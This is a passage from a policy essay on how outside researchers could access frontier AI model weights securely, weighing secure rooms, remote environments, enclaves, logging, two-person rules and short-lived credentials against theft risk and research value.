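Outside researchers already use secure rooms to study other kinds of confidential data. The US Census Bureau and its partners run research centres where approved academics study records about individuals and businesses, and staff check the results before anything leaves. Foreign researchers can apply if they have lived in the United States for three of the past five years. In a copyright lawsuit brought by authors, OpenAI agreed in 2024 to let the plaintiffs' side inspect its training data on a computer without internet access at its San Francisco office.

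Neither example involved frontier model weights, and a secure room suits reading documents better than running experiments on thousands of chips. A secure room can also reintroduce nationality screening through visa rules. A researcher in Bangalore would need an American visa to use one in San Francisco, even if the company had no objection to her nationality.

Remote environments are more promising for research on a model's internals. The researcher sends code to the computers that hold the model, the code runs there, and only approved results come back. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a service led by Northeastern University, lets academics study the internal activity of large models this way. It shows that the method works for real research, but the weights of the models it hosts are already public, so a thief would gain nothing by stealing them.

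Trials with closed models have been smaller. In a 2024 pilot, the nonprofit OpenMined worked with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute on an evaluation inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that hides the model from the tester and the test questions from the developer. They used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, as a stand-in, so the pilot tested the procedure but not whether it could protect a model worth billions.

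Information about a model's weights can leak even when researchers can't access the weights file. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered one complete layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20 by sending queries and analysing the probabilities returned. One layer is far from a working copy, and OpenAI changed its service in response. But researchers who study a model's internals need much more detailed outputs, so a remote environment has to limit how much data each project can take away.

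**Logging.** Developers can already log every prompt an outside evaluator sends through their systems, so logging is the most used control so far. The Google and xAI cases show that a log's usefulness depends on the people and software that review it. Companies can also add limits that act immediately. For example, Anthropic said in 2025 that it restricts how fast data can flow out of the systems that hold its weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to move them, which gives the company a chance to notice.

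A developer that can read logs of every test an evaluator runs could train its next model to pass those tests, or learn of an embarrassing result before the evaluator is ready to publish. A neutral body could hold the logs and open them only after an alert, but the developer would have to trust it to react quickly.

**Two-person rules.** After Edward Snowden, an American contractor with a Top Secret clearance, took classified files in 2013, the National Security Agency began to require two people for some of its system administrators' work. Anthropic said in 2025 that it required a second person's authorisation for access to model weights. These rules apply to staff, but an outside team could follow the same rule if an employee of the developer approved each sensitive step. The employee would need enough time and expertise to understand the request. People also do favours without asking why,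 as the colleague who scanned Ding's badge did.

Time-limited credentials are common in pre-release testing, where evaluators may have only a few weeks before a launch. They protect against forgotten accounts and stolen passwords. They would not have stopped Ding or Li, who were both current employees when they copied the files or allegedly did so. Short access periods also weaken the science, because researchers may be unable to repeat an experiment when someone questions the result.

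These controls don't depend on identifying the thief, so they also work against thieves the screen clears, an average of 0.5 in the example. They also reduce what the screen is worth. If nothing else would stop a theft, refusing a flagged person who seeks access to the weights prevents an average of $2.2 million in damage. If other controls stopped 95% of attempts, refusal would prevent only about $112,000 in damage, less than the $200,000 cost of losing the researcher. On these assumptions, refusal stops being worthwhile once other controls stop more than about 91% of attempts. No AI company has published the share of attempts its controls stop, and it would be hard to measure because companies learn of the attempts they catch but only some of those they miss.
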